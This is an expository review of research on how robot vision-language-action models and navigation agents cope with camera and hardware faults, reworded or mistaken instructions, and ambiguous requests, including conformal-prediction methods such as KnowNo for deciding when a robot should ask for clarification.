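The benchmark defines the starting-pose test as changing only the arm's initial joint angles, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a change in the robot's appearance or embodiment. GR00T-N1.7's low score on this test therefore reflects an unfamiliar pose rather than a different robot. Wang and colleagues consider only their results for π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM faithful enough to the official procedure for strict comparison. Averaging only those three gives almost the same results: 60% for the camera, 62% for the starting pose and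 95% for light.

### Faults in the hardware

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept every LIBERO task the same and changed only the robot's hardware and set-up. They tested nine models with eleven kinds of fault at five severities, and ran 500 attempts per condition. The eight models that could run all four suites averaged 93.2% success without a fault, 91.4% at the mildest severity, 76.7% at the middle one and 50.9% at the highest. The table gives these models' average success at the middle severity.

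| Fault | Middle severity | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main camera moved around the scene | 20 degrees, distance changed by a factor of 1.2 | 44.8 |
| Main camera turned on the spot | 10 degrees | 59.6 |
| Arm's base moved | 5 cm and 10 degrees | 69.2 |
| Arm moves in a rotated direction | 10 degrees | 75.2 |
| Different lens on the main camera | field of view changed by 8 degrees | 77.7 |
| Wrong control rate | 50 commands a second instead of 20 | 78.6 |
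| Table raised or lowered (two suites) | 4 cm | 84.6 |
| Gripper pads worn or oversized | 15% | 84.6 |
| Wrist camera knocked | 4 degrees and 10 mm | 89.0 |
| Movements too large or too small | 20% | 90.8 |
| Noise in the hand position reported to the model | 10 mm and 2 degrees | 93.1 |

Four of these faults leave the camera images unchanged until the arm moves: rotated movements, wrong movement sizes, a wrong control rate and noise in the reported position. To test whether visual training helps with them, Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version that Fei and colleagues had retrained on perturbed scenes. Averaged over the five severities, the retrained version did better when the main camera turned (86.7% against 70.1%), moved (78.7% against 59.0%) or had a different lens (92.2% against 87.4%). The two versions were within about two points of each other on every other fault,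 including rotated movements (66.3% for the retrained version and 67.3% for the original).

Cui and colleagues conclude that training on visual perturbations does not help with faults that leave the images unchanged. Their results suggest that it also does not help with some faults that do change the images. The retrained model handled a knocked wrist camera no better than the original model did, presumably because its extra training did not include moving that camera.

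Rotating the movements barely affected X-VLA, whose success rate was 96.8%, compared with 97.6% normally. Most of the models output a change in position, such as two centimetres forward, and their errors can add up if the arm moves in the wrong direction. X-VLA instead outputs the position the hand should reach. If each attempt to reach that position covers the right distance but goes 25 degrees off course, the first attempt leaves the hand at 43% of its original distance from the target, and the third leaves it at 8%. Cui and colleagues suggest this repeated correction as the likely explanation, though X-VLA's training also differs from that of the other models. Outputting a target position did not protect X-VLA against camera faults, and its success rate was only 29.5% when the main camera moved.

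A control rate of five commands a second reduced success more than any other fault at any severity, to an average of 15.3%. The slower rate gives the arm more time to carry out each command. In one sequence that Cui and colleagues replayed, the arm covered 64% of each requested movement instead of 17%, so it overshot. OpenVLA-OFT also performs eight actions before it uses a new image, which takes 1.6 seconds at this rate instead of 0.4. Allowing four times as long for the task raised its retained performance only from 10% to 21%. Restoring the 0.4-second interval between images raised it to 80%, so most of the loss came from acting on old images.

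Noise in the reported hand position did no harm because most of the models hardly use that information, and some never receive it. When Cui and colleagues fed the same noise to the controller that moves the arm, errors of two centimetres reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success in the Spatial suite to 47%. A faulty joint sensor on a physical robot would mislead both the model and the controller, so the nearly perfect score in the table understates the danger.

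### Twenty-two perturbations and a doubtful baseline

Chen and colleagues perturbed more parts of the control loop than the other teams. Their 22 perturbations affect images, instructions, the arm's reported state, its commands and the objects in the scene. They tested seven models at three severities of each perturbation, and each model attempted every task five times in every condition. The models' success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without perturbations, and their average success rates ranged from 40% to 63% with them. Covering part of the image was the most damaging perturbation overall, and models retained an average of 33% of their performance under it.

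The gap between clean and perturbed results is hard to trust. π0.5 scored 97% in the clean runs but 74.5% when images were saved as high-quality JPEG files, which barely alters them. It scored 74% with the mildest change in brightness and with the mildest random pixel noise. It did better with five distracting objects on the table (93%) than with one (75.5%). Some other difference between the clean and perturbed runs probably lowered most of the perturbed scores, so the retained-performance figures overstate the models' fragility.

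One result also conflicts with the hardware tests by Cui and colleagues. Both teams used the same released version of OpenVLA-OFT and added five centimetres of noise to the reported hand position. The model succeeded in 94.7% of attempts in the test by Cui and colleagues, but only 11.5% in the test by Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also added more noise to the hand's orientation, 15 degrees instead of eight, but Cui and colleagues found that even a completely corrupted report did no harm in the Spatial suite. The teams may have inserted the noise at different points, with some of it reaching the controller in the test by Chen and colleagues.

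Comparisons between perturbations for the same model are safer, since the unexplained loss affects most of them. At the highest severity, π0.5 scored 74.5% with changed brightness, 31.5% with a shifted camera and 0.5% with motion blur. TBD-VLA, which generates actions differently, still scored 64.5% under the same blur. Delaying π0.5's commands by five control steps, or a quarter of a second, cut its score to 35%. In a pilot test by Cui and colleagues, a 400-millisecond delay cut OpenVLA-OFT's score from 97% to 1%. They left delay out of their scores because software around the model can remove the problem by waiting for the arm to settle before planning again. That works in LIBERO, where objects stay still in the meantime, but would help less if a person were reaching across the table.

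### Why geometry matters more than appearance

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how each change affects the link between image and movement. New lighting alters an object's colours but not its position in the image. When the camera moves, the object is still recognisable, but its position in the image no longer corresponds to the same reaching movement.

If a camera one metre from a cup turns by 10 degrees, the cup appears where an object about 18 centimetres to one side would have appeared before. The simulated gripper in LIBERO opens about eight centimetres, so a model that has learned a fixed reach for each part of the image will miss the cup. A model that compares the positions of the cup and gripper in the same image can correct its reach, because both have shifted together. The 59.6% success rate after a turn of this size suggests that many models make this comparison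 to some extent, or rely on the wrist camera.

Moving a camera can also put an object out of view, which would make the test unfair. Cui and colleagues checked for this by replaying demonstrations under every altered camera, and found that an essential object was out of view in about 5% of the attempts. In one severe condition, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 23% of attempts even though every essential object stayed visible.

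An unfamiliar starting pose causes trouble even though the camera has not moved. The demonstrations contain no movement from that pose, and imitation learning handles starting states like this badly.

Pretraining may help policies more with changes in appearance than with changes in geometry. In the tests by Morgan and colleagues, visual changes, most of them to colour, texture or lighting, reduced ACT's success by about 29% on average and π0.5's by 8% to 10%. They attribute the difference to π0.5's larger image network and its training on web data. Web photographs show cups in many kinds of light, but not how a particular arm should reach for one when the camera is in a new position. Both policies did poorly when the objects started in new places, which cut ACT's success by 41% and π0.5's by 51% in the two-arm tests.

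The ranking still depends on how severe researchers made each change, because ten degrees of camera rotation and a change in lamp colour cannot be measured in the same unit. Strong blur changes only the image's appearance, but it stopped π0.5 almost completely. The changes that newer models handle well are those that preserve objects' outlines and positions.

### What physical trials have checked

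Morgan and colleagues repeated some of their perturbations on a physical arm. They trained one ACT policy on five tasks, such as lifting a cube and taking a dish from a rack. They then tested it under seven conditions: no change, a different object size, a new colour for the object, background, table or light, and no instruction. They ran 20 attempts at each task under each condition, or 700 in all.

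Simulated success rates accounted for about half the variation in physical success rates (R² = 0.49). Some of the mismatch must be chance, since 20 attempts give only a rough success rate. The simulator predicted relative effects better. Retained performance in simulation and on the physical arm differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. That is close enough to identify a perturbation that halves success, but not to rank several with similar effects.

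The trial did not move the camera, change the arm's hardware or give it a new starting pose, so it did not check the perturbations that did the most damage in simulation. It also used ACT, which has no pretraining and apparently ignores its instructions, so the results may not carry over to a VLA.

How often such faults occur in use is also unknown. Cui and colleagues do not claim that even their mildest settings match the drift of real robots. Their results suggest that a kitchen robot will have little trouble if its camera rarely shifts by more than two degrees, but will often miss the cup if cleaning the lens regularly shifts the camera by ten. A simulator also counts every miss as the same failure, whether the gripper closes beside the cup or spills hot tea on someone.

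## Tests with reworded, incomplete and mistaken instructions

LIBERO's instructions, such as "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet", are short, typed and correct. A person in a kitchen is more likely to add a "please", chat about something else at the same time, or name the wrong shelf. Most tests of such instructions don't let the agent ask what the speaker meant, although asking can help. In *VLNVerse* (2025), a simulated navigation benchmark, an agent's success rate rose from 42.2% to 67.0% when it could ask questions of a language model that had information about the surroundings.

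A success rate counts failures without distinguishing their causes. If a robot is told "bring me the mug" and returns with a glass, it may have misread the words, perhaps because its training instructions always said "cup". It may have read "mug" correctly but matched it to the wrong object. Or it may not have used the words at all, and repeated the movement that went with this scene in training.

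A tester can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If the robot succeeds when the speaker says "cup", the wording was the problem. If it succeeds once the glass is off the table, it was probably confusing the two objects. If it brings the glass whatever anyone says, it is not using the words. LIBERO-Plus found the same problem using blank instructions.

### Paraphrases and stray remarks

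*Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa* (Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues, 2026) tested four VLAs on LIBERO and a fifth, LLARP, in Habitat 2.0, a simulated home where the robot also has to navigate between pieces of furniture. Five crowdworkers reworded each command, and the researchers kept only the versions that preserved its meaning.

The researchers also left the command unchanged and added an irrelevant remark before or after it. Some remarks had nothing to do with robots and were either a single linking word ("moreover"), three to five words ("nostalgia strikes after dinner") or seven to ten words long. Others were short but closer to a robot command: a description of an object, an order the robot cannot carry out ("bite into the soft plum"), or the location of another object ("the bowl is in the basket").

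The table gives success rates in percent. The first three rows are averages over the four LIBERO suites, but MoDE was tested only on the Long suite.

| Model | Original | One word | Short remark | Long remark | Description | Impossible order | Location | Human paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75 | 71 | 54 | 39 | 50 | 46 | 46 | 58 |
| UniAct | 70 | 62 | 48 | 37 | 43 | 42 | 43 | 39 |
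| π0 | 94 | 93 | 87 | 68 | 83 | 80 | 74 | 84 |
| MoDE | 96 | 94 | 92 | 80 | 88 | 85 | 84 | 91 |
| LLARP | 98 | 98 | 91 | 61 | 90 | 58 | 46 | 84 |

The paper reports that human paraphrases reduced performance by nearly 20%, but the drop varied too much between models for one figure to be useful. π0 lost 10 points, OpenVLA 17 and UniAct 31. In the Object suite, UniAct's score fell from 86.5% to 44.6%. The crowdworkers' paraphrases were ordinary, mostly using synonyms and polite words such as "could".

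Paraphrases written by a language model were an unreliable substitute for human ones. LLARP succeeded in 97.4% of attempts with the language model's paraphrases and 83.7% with human ones, while π0 did worse with the language model's paraphrases in the Goal suite (71.2% against 78.5%). LIBERO-Plus used a language model to reword its instructions, so its scores on reworded instructions may not apply to instructions people give.

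According to the paper's abstract, random remarks can reduce performance by less than 10%, while command-like remarks of the same length can reduce it by around 50%. LLARP fits that description, succeeding in 91% of attempts after a short random remark and 46% after a remark about location. OpenVLA does not, because a short random remark lowered its success rate from 75% to 54%, and a location remark lowered it only a little further, to 46%. LLARP's figures in the table cover only remarks placed before the command. When the location remark came after the command, LLARP succeeded in 58.9% of attempts.

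Altered instructions did more harm when the scene gave fewer clues to the task. All ten tasks in the Goal suite use the same objects in the same layout, so only the instruction identifies the task. Long remarks cut π0's success rate from 91.5% to 44.8% in that suite, but only from 97.5% to 84.9% in the Object suite. Part of the robustness in the Object suite may therefore come from models completing tasks without using the instruction.

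Videos of the runs show that, without a remark, OpenVLA and π0 generally reached for the right object and failed later, while moving it. With a remark, they sometimes went for a wrong object from the start. When a long remark came before the instruction to turn on the stove, π0 picked up a cup. LLARP was told to find a lid, but also that there was an apple on the sofa. It went to the sofa, clearly acting on the remark it should have ignored, and then wandered around the home trying to pick up a box, a strawberry, a toy aeroplane and other objects.

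### Filtering the command first

Moskalenko and colleagues also used a language model, prompted with three worked examples, to remove irrelevant words from commands before the VLA received them. With an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, this filter restored the original LIBERO commands after almost every kind of remark, so success returned to its original level. Impossible orders were the main exception, but filtering still raised OpenVLA's success rate in the Goal suite from 28.0% to 73.0%, compared with 77.5% originally. For commands with location remarks, filtering brought LLARP's success rate from 46.2% back to 98.3%.

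In an earlier version of the paper, Pugacheva, Moskalenko and colleagues (2025) claimed that filtering recovered up to 98.5% of the original performance. The published version is more cautious and describes command-like remarks as still difficult. The results support this caution for small filters, since the best one with up to three billion parameters brought LLARP back to only 79% after location remarks. The larger filter's performance also depended partly on having examples of the kinds of remark it would meet. When all three examples contained random remarks, LLARP reached 77.6% after impossible orders instead of 94.9%.

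Filtering made almost no difference to paraphrases, since they contain little to remove. With the filter, OpenVLA's success rate on them ranged from one point higher to three points lower, depending on the suite. The filter also made some complete instructions underspecified. It shortened "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it" to "put the moka pot on it", and it cut one request for a lid down to "Bring it to the sofa".

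### Wrong words in route instructions

Unlike a remark, which the agent should ignore, a mistaken instruction gives it wrong information. Taioli, Rosa and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, tested agents on such errors in written routes through simulated buildings. The agent moves forward 25 centimetres at a time or turns by 15 degrees, and it succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal.

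The researchers replaced words in correct instructions to imitate mistakes people make. They swapped directions for their opposites, rooms for ones that are often next door, and objects for others often found in the same room. They tested BEVBert, then the leading agent for this task, on the same routes with both the correct and the altered instructions. They also trained a separate network to detect the errors and find the wrong words.

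| Error | Words changed | Drop in success (%) | Detection (AUC) | Distance from the wrong word (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 1 | 18.6 | 0.58 | 8.1 |
| Room | 1 | 6.7 | 0.80 | 7.7 |
| Object | 1 | 8.5 | 0.74 | 9.2 |
| Room and object | 2 | 11.5 | 0.91 | 7.3 |
| All three | 3 | 30.6 | 0.94 | 6.1 |

The paper defines the drop as a difference between two success rates but also calls it a relative decrease. A direction error would therefore lower a 55% success rate to 36% if the drop is a difference, or to 45% if it is relative. Either way, one wrong direction lowered success more than a wrong room and a wrong object together.

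AUC is the chance that the detector gives a faulty instruction a higher suspicion score than a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The most harmful single error, a wrong direction, was also the hardest to detect. If an instruction names the wrong room or object, the agent may never see it, which is a sign of the error. But most junctions have a left turn, so an agent wrongly told to turn left can usually do so, and signs of the mistake appear later, if at all. In the paper's example, the agent turned the wrong way, never passed the "big clock" mentioned in the instruction, and still stopped in the wrong place. The figure of 0.94 is probably too high, because the researchers used the same set of routes to choose the final version of the detector.

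The detector was worse at finding the wrong word than the paper suggests. The instructions average about 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), so if errors are spread evenly, always guessing the middle would miss by about eight tokens on average. The detector did no better than this for direction and object errors, and was clearly better only when an instruction contained several errors.

### Requests for things that are not there

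An instruction to stop by the lamp is a false-premise instruction if there is a sink but no lamp. BEVBert can only go forward, turn or stop, so it cannot report that the lamp is missing, and neither can any VLA that outputs only movements. If asked for a cup when the table is bare, such a model still has to output some movement, possibly something like LLARP's tour of the home. The tests by Moskalenko and colleagues included impossible orders, but they do not measure how a model responds to a false premise, because each impossible order came with a feasible command and the score depended only on that command.

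A robot that can refuse instructions will also refuse some valid ones. Taioli and colleagues ran their detector, with a strict alarm threshold, on the original, supposedly correct instructions. It flagged 25 of 1,839, and a manual check found that eight of those were wrong. Refusing all 25 would therefore have blocked 17 apparently valid instructions, about 1% of the total. On a second dataset, with longer routes and a different agent, the detector flagged 118 of 3,669 instructions, and ten of those were faulty. Because the researchers checked only the flagged instructions, these figures do not show how many errors the strict threshold missed.

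Lowering the threshold for flagging an instruction catches more errors but also blocks more valid requests. The detector's AUC averaged 0.79 over the five error types. If the suspicion scores of correct and faulty instructions follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUC would catch about 44% of faulty instructions while wrongly flagging 10% of correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 requests were faulty, the robot would refuse 22 of those and 95 valid ones, so about four in five refusals would be mistakes.

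The detector also needs the views that the agent collected along its route, so the robot has already gone to the wrong room by the time the detector raises an alarm. A robot in a corridor loses a minute this way, but a robot arm may have knocked something over by then.

### Speech and the text a robot receives

Crowdworkers typed the paraphrases that Moskalenko and colleagues tested, whereas a household robot would usually receive the output of a speech recogniser. Sun and colleagues point out that passing noise can keep a robot from recognising what someone said, and they treat the result as a form of ambiguity. Engineers usually score recognisers by word error rate:

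WER = ( *S* + *D* + *I* ) / *N*

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and *N* is the number of words the person spoke. If "bring me the cup" is transcribed as "bring me the cap", the rate is 25% and the robot receives a false-premise instruction. The rate is also 25% if it is transcribed as "bring the cup", although the meaning is unchanged.

The altered routes give a rough idea of how much one substitution can affect success. One wrong word in about 32, an error rate of 3%, reduced success by 18.6% when the word was a direction and 6.7% when it was a room. However, Taioli and colleagues chose their swaps to imitate faulty memory, and a speech recogniser is unlikely to mistake "left" for "right". In the driving tests by Liao and colleagues, deleting words more than tripled one planner's path error.

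Noise and accent are likely to cause different patterns of error. A boiling kettle may mask a word once, so repeating the command can help. Repetition helps less when the recogniser handles an accent badly, because the same mistake will tend to recur, much like a bias in a sensor. A conversation in the background adds words to the transcript. The LIBERO remarks imitate this fairly well, since they run into the command without punctuation, as they might in a raw transcript.

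Moskalenko and colleagues left out typing errors, reasoning that software can correct them beforehand. Speech recognition errors are harder to correct this way because they are usually real words. A spelling checker will not flag "cap" when the speaker said "cup", and if the recogniser passes on only its best guess, the robot has no information that "cup" was nearly as likely.

### Incomplete instructions, and when less detail seems to help

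Navigation generally fails more often when instructions lack details. *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (2026) scored route instructions for how clearly they specified the path and the stopping place. Instructions from failed runs scored 17.7 points lower on the stopping place than those from successful runs. The paper concludes that ambiguity directly makes failure more likely, but the result is a correlation, and people may give vaguer directions for harder routes.

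In one example from *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), the agent had to leave a kitchen and enter the second bedroom on the left. It left the kitchen correctly but then chose the wrong one of several similar doorways, which looks like a matching failure.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran*, found a case in which agents succeeded more often with vaguer instructions. They built 20 household tasks in a simple grid world and generated instructions for each at several levels of detail, from "clean the shoes" to single steps such as soaking the rag. They measured detail by width, the largest number of facts the agent must track at once. For example, to clean a second shoe, the agent must keep hold of the rag, keep it wet, leave the first shoe clean and get closer to the second, so the width is four.

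When the researchers trained and tested agents on instructions with the same level of detail, success was high with fine instructions, lowest with medium ones, and higher with coarse ones. They suggest that agents trained on coarse instructions rely mainly on vision. One coarse instruction covers many fine ones, so it is easier to guess from the scene. A network that predicted the instruction from the image alone had a 40% lower loss for coarse instructions than for fine ones.

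This result comes from household tasks, not route-following, and depends on the agent's training data, so it does not mean that a speaker should be vague. Agents trained on a mixture of all levels did worse as width increased, whether the task needed few instructions or many. Agents trained only on fine instructions succeeded in 34.9% of attempts at width zero and 1.0% at width three, although fewer tasks had instructions that wide.

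The explanation also holds only partly. The coarse-trained agents did depend less on the instruction, since removing it lowered their success rate by 20 points, compared with 36 for the fine-trained agents. But they still used it. Without any instruction they succeeded in 12.8% of attempts, which implies about 33% with the full one, so they lost more than half their successes. With only a statement of the overall goal, they succeeded in 15.6%, barely more than with no instruction.

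The agent in *Structure over Reasoning* (October 2026) reached 36.2% of its goals with detailed instructions and 51.6% with coarse ones. It had no training on the navigation task, so it could not have learned there to ignore coarse instructions. The experiment compared rival agents at each level of detail and did not test the effect of detail itself. The 30-step limit on movement may explain part of the gap, since raising it to 40 steps increased the agent's success with detailed instructions to 42.1%.

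## Experiments on when a robot should ask

A language-model planner told to "bring me the cup" will usually name one cup even when there are two, so the robot needs a separate way to decide when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method for this called KnowNo, and researchers often compare later methods with it.

### How KnowNo decides

The planner receives the instruction and a text description of the scene, and lists four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The planner then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software reads the probability the planner gives to each letter. The software compares letters rather than whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

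Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, shortens the robot's list of options while keeping the right one on it in a proportion of cases that the designer chooses. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

To shorten the list, the method needs calibration cases, which are example tasks with the right option marked. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability the planner gave to the right option, so a high score means that the planner doubted the right answer. With *N* cases and an error target of ε, the software sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

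*k* = ⌈ ( *N* + 1 )( 1 − ε ) ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. It keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus that score.

With 19 calibration cases and a 10% error target, *k* is 20 × 0.9, or 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.75, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.25. Suppose the planner gives a probability of 0.50 to the left cup, 0.30 to the right cup, 0.12 to a bowl and 0.08 to "an option not listed here". Only the two cups meet this threshold, so the robot asks which one the person wants. If the 18th score had been 0.55, the threshold would have been 0.45 and the robot would have fetched the left cup without asking.

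The 18th score works because the score for a new task of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when ranked with the other 19. It has a 90% chance of landing in the first 18, where the right option passes the threshold. This holds even if the planner's probabilities are inaccurate. If the planner often gives the right option a low probability, the threshold is lower and the robot asks more questions.

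A simpler method, which Ren and colleagues call Simple Set, adds options in order of probability until their total exceeds 90%. In the example, it would need three options (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.92), so the robot would also offer the bowl. The method also relies on the planner's probabilities being right.

A robot with a 95% chance of being right at each of five independent steps has only a 77% chance of getting all five right. KnowNo therefore scores each multi-step calibration plan by its least confident step and sets one threshold for whole plans.

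### Conditions of the guarantee

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected, and the true rate from one small set can be much lower. With 19 cases, one set in a hundred would give a true rate below about 70%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and made the target stricter to allow for this. To be 99% sure of a rate of at least 85%, a designer with 400 cases has to aim for about 89%. Labelling the cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

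The calibration cases also have to resemble the tasks the robot meets in use, so cases from a tidy kitchen with three objects give no guarantee in a cluttered one. The list of options has to include the right one. The catch-all option partly meets this condition, because the person can supply the missing action if that option passes the threshold. The guarantee also fails if the person gives a wrong answer, as remote assistants also sometimes do.

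The main limitation Ren and colleagues name is that the text must also describe the scene correctly. If grease on the lens hides one of two cups, the planner receives a description of only one cup, leaves one option on its list and acts without asking.

Even when every condition holds, the rate is an average over tasks. If 80 of 100 tasks are clear and 20 are ambiguous, a robot could reach 90% by getting all the clear ones right but only half of the ambiguous ones. The method also gives every mistake the same weight, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts no more than fetching the wrong cup. And in theory it minimises the average length of the list, not the number of questions. Two lists of two options lead to two questions, while a list of one and a list of three have the same average length but lead to only one question.

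### KnowNo's trials

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo in a simulator with three bowls and three blocks. The instructions left out which object the person meant, how many blocks to move, or on which side of a bowl to put a block. Overall, KnowNo came closer to the target success rate of 85% than the other methods, and at some success rates it needed up to 24% less human help than Simple Set.

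They then used physical robots. One arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, which the planner only partly knew, with a target of 75%. A mobile robot in an office kitchen picked up objects and put them in drawers or bins, with a target of 85%. The researchers tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation so that they could compare the questions the two methods asked. All figures are percentages.

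| Task | Method | Plan right | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76 | 74 | 92 |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76 | 72 | 100 |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41 | 38 | 0 |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87 | 76 | 67 |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62 | 51 | 0 |

KnowNo met both targets for planning. Its guarantee covers only the choice of action, however, and in the kitchen the robot completed just 76% of tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out the chosen action.

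The questions were also frequent. KnowNo asked in 67 of 100 kitchen tasks, but in the trials without help, the planner's first choice was wrong in 38 of 100. If the two sets of trials were alike, the robot would have chosen correctly without asking in at least 29 of those 67 tasks. Some of those correct choices would have been luck, since a robot that picks one of two cups at random is right half the time.

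KnowNo asked for help more often when GPT-3.5, a weaker model, replaced the original planner. GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E whatever they stood for. KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks.

### Needed and needless questions in AmbiK

A help rate doesn't show whether the robot asked about the right tasks. *AmbiK*, the dataset of kitchen tasks mentioned earlier, can be used to measure this because it has 1,000 pairs of instructions, one clear and one ambiguous, that differ by a few words. In one pair, the clear instruction is to fill the glass food storage container with honey. The ambiguous version leaves out "glass", and the kitchen also has a plastic container.

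In the dataset, a robot is meant to ask only when the answer depends on the person's preferences, as in 42% of the pairs. In another 42.5%, common sense should be enough. The remaining 15.5% concern safety, such as which plate can go in the microwave. A robot should usually work these out without asking, though a needless question about safety is easier to forgive. The scenes contain about 23 objects on average, compared with three or four in KnowNo's tasks.

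The researchers calibrated three methods, KnowNo, LAP and LofreeCP, on 100 tasks with a success target of 80% and tested them on 800. LAP multiplies each option's probability by an estimate of whether the action is feasible. LofreeCP replaces the probabilities with measures such as how often the model gives the same answer. The table leaves out pairings of method and model in which the robot never asked, except for KnowNo with the two GPT models.

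| Method | Model | Asked on clear tasks (%) | Asked on preference tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| KnowNo | GPT-4 | 0 | 0 |
| KnowNo | Llama-2-7B | 58 | 56 |
| KnowNo | Llama-3-8B | 52 | 50 |
| LAP | Llama-3-8B | 8 | 8 |
| LofreeCP | GPT-3.5 | 34 | 24 |
| LofreeCP | GPT-4 | 22 | 18 |
| LofreeCP | Llama-2-7B | 100 | 99 |
| LofreeCP | Llama-3-8B | 75 | 77 |

The first column of figures shows needless questions and the second shows needed ones. Only LofreeCP with Llama-3-8B asked more often when a question was needed than when it was not, and only by two points. The others would have done as well by asking at random at a suitable rate.

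*AmbiK* attributes the poor results largely to language models' unreliable probabilities. Those cannot be the whole explanation, because conformal prediction is supposed to compensate for bad probabilities by making the robot ask more often. On clear tasks with GPT-4, KnowNo's shortened lists contained only 9% of the keywords that the right actions required, compared with 69% when the researchers simply asked GPT-4 for its best option.

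The published threshold for both GPT models rounds to 1.00, and their help rates make sense only if this is the lowest probability an option can have and stay on the list. Two options cannot both have probabilities above 0.5, so no list could have held more than one option, and most were probably empty. KnowNo as Ren and colleagues designed it asks for help when the list is empty, but *AmbiK* counts a question only when the list has more than one option. The scoring may therefore account for some of the GPT models' failure to ask for help. The Llama models had thresholds of 0.26 and 0.17, which almost never leave an empty list, so their failure to tell the tasks apart is better evidence against the method.

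The same team also ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on its original kitchen tasks, where it asked in 85% of cases and succeeded in 79%. *AmbiK* classifies 57% of those tasks as ambiguous. Even if the robot asked about all of those, it also asked about roughly two-thirds of the clear tasks. The four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Finding out what is unclear

KnowNo produces a question whenever several options survive, whatever the reason. Several later methods try to find the reason first.

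CLARA, published in 2024, gives the planner the same request several times, changing the order of the objects in the scene description each time. If the planner's answers differ, CLARA treats the request as uncertain and then classifies it as ambiguous or infeasible. This catches a planner that picks whichever cup is listed first, but it would miss one that always picks the ceramic cup, because the answers would all be the same.

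Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate three things separately. Small networks read the language model's internal state and predict whether the task is ambiguous (*A*, from 0 to 1), how likely the plan is to succeed (*p*), and how unfamiliar the task is (*F*). The combined uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − ( 1 − 0.6*A* ) *p* + 30*F*

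On KnowNo's kitchen tasks, this score had a rank correlation of 0.45 with whether the robot succeeded, compared with 0.34 for the probability of KnowNo's top option. Asking a language model whether the request was ambiguous gave 0.43, almost as high as this score. The score's lead over KnowNo was larger on the simulated table with bowls and blocks, at 0.64 against 0.30. The comparison uses only KnowNo's raw probability and leaves out its calibrated lists. Yin and colleagues have not calibrated their score to success rates, and the networks must be retrained for each set of tasks.

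Adding the estimates together also hides which one raised the score. Among familiar tasks, where *F* is near zero, a fully ambiguous task with a 90% chance of success scores 0.64, and a perfectly clear task with a 40% chance scores 0.60. Asking what the person wants would help with the first task but not the second, where the robot should try another plan or say that it probably can't do the job.

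*Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents SG-CoT, a method that looks for ambiguity in the scene. A vision-language model turns the camera image into a scene graph, which records objects, their attributes and relations such as "the block is inside the red bowl". The planner requests parts of the graph, for example all the red bowls. If it finds two, it can request what is inside each and ask, "Did you mean the yellow block or the blue block?"

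The experiment compared SG-CoT with other planners, including CLARA and a version of Inner Monologue that could ask questions, in 400 simulated trials, 100 of them with clear instructions. All the planners used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot asked a question, followed by the percentage in which it completed the task.

| Problem | CLARA | Inner Monologue | SG-CoT |
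|---|---|---|---|
| Two matching objects | 48 / 47 | 70 / 62 | 77 / 51 |
| Object missing | 37 / 33 | 81 / 48 | 96 / 86 |
| Vague instruction | 70 / 60 | 95 / 93 | 99 / 98 |

SG-CoT was particularly good at detecting that an object was missing. Most of the models in the previous section cannot report this kind of false premise. With two matching objects, SG-CoT asked more often than Inner Monologue but completed fewer tasks. A trial failed if the robot asked but named the wrong kind of ambiguity, which may explain much of the difference.

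Rana and colleagues do not report results for clear instructions separately. If their overall scores are plain averages of the four groups, SG-CoT went straight to the correct action in only about 48% of clear trials, compared with about 58% for Inner Monologue, and eventually completed about 77%. Many of its questions in those trials were therefore probably unnecessary. SG-CoT also processed about 5,700 tokens per task, 15 times as many as Inner Monologue. The tests did not include a physical robot, where the scene graph would contain perception errors.

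### Using other evidence before asking

People often point when they say "that cup", and a robot that turns to look may not need to ask. Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Take That for Me*, built a robot that locates an unseen speaker by sound, turns round and works out where the person is pointing. It multiplies three probabilities for each object it has mapped: how well the object fits the words, how well its position fits "this" or "that", and how close it is to the line of the person's arm. GPT-4o then examines the five most likely objects and asks one question if it still cannot choose. After that, the robot takes the most likely object.

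The method that used both sound localisation and questions performed about 1.3 times as well as methods with neither when the speaker was in view, and twice as well when the speaker was out of view. Because the methods differed in both features, the comparison does not show how much the questions contributed.

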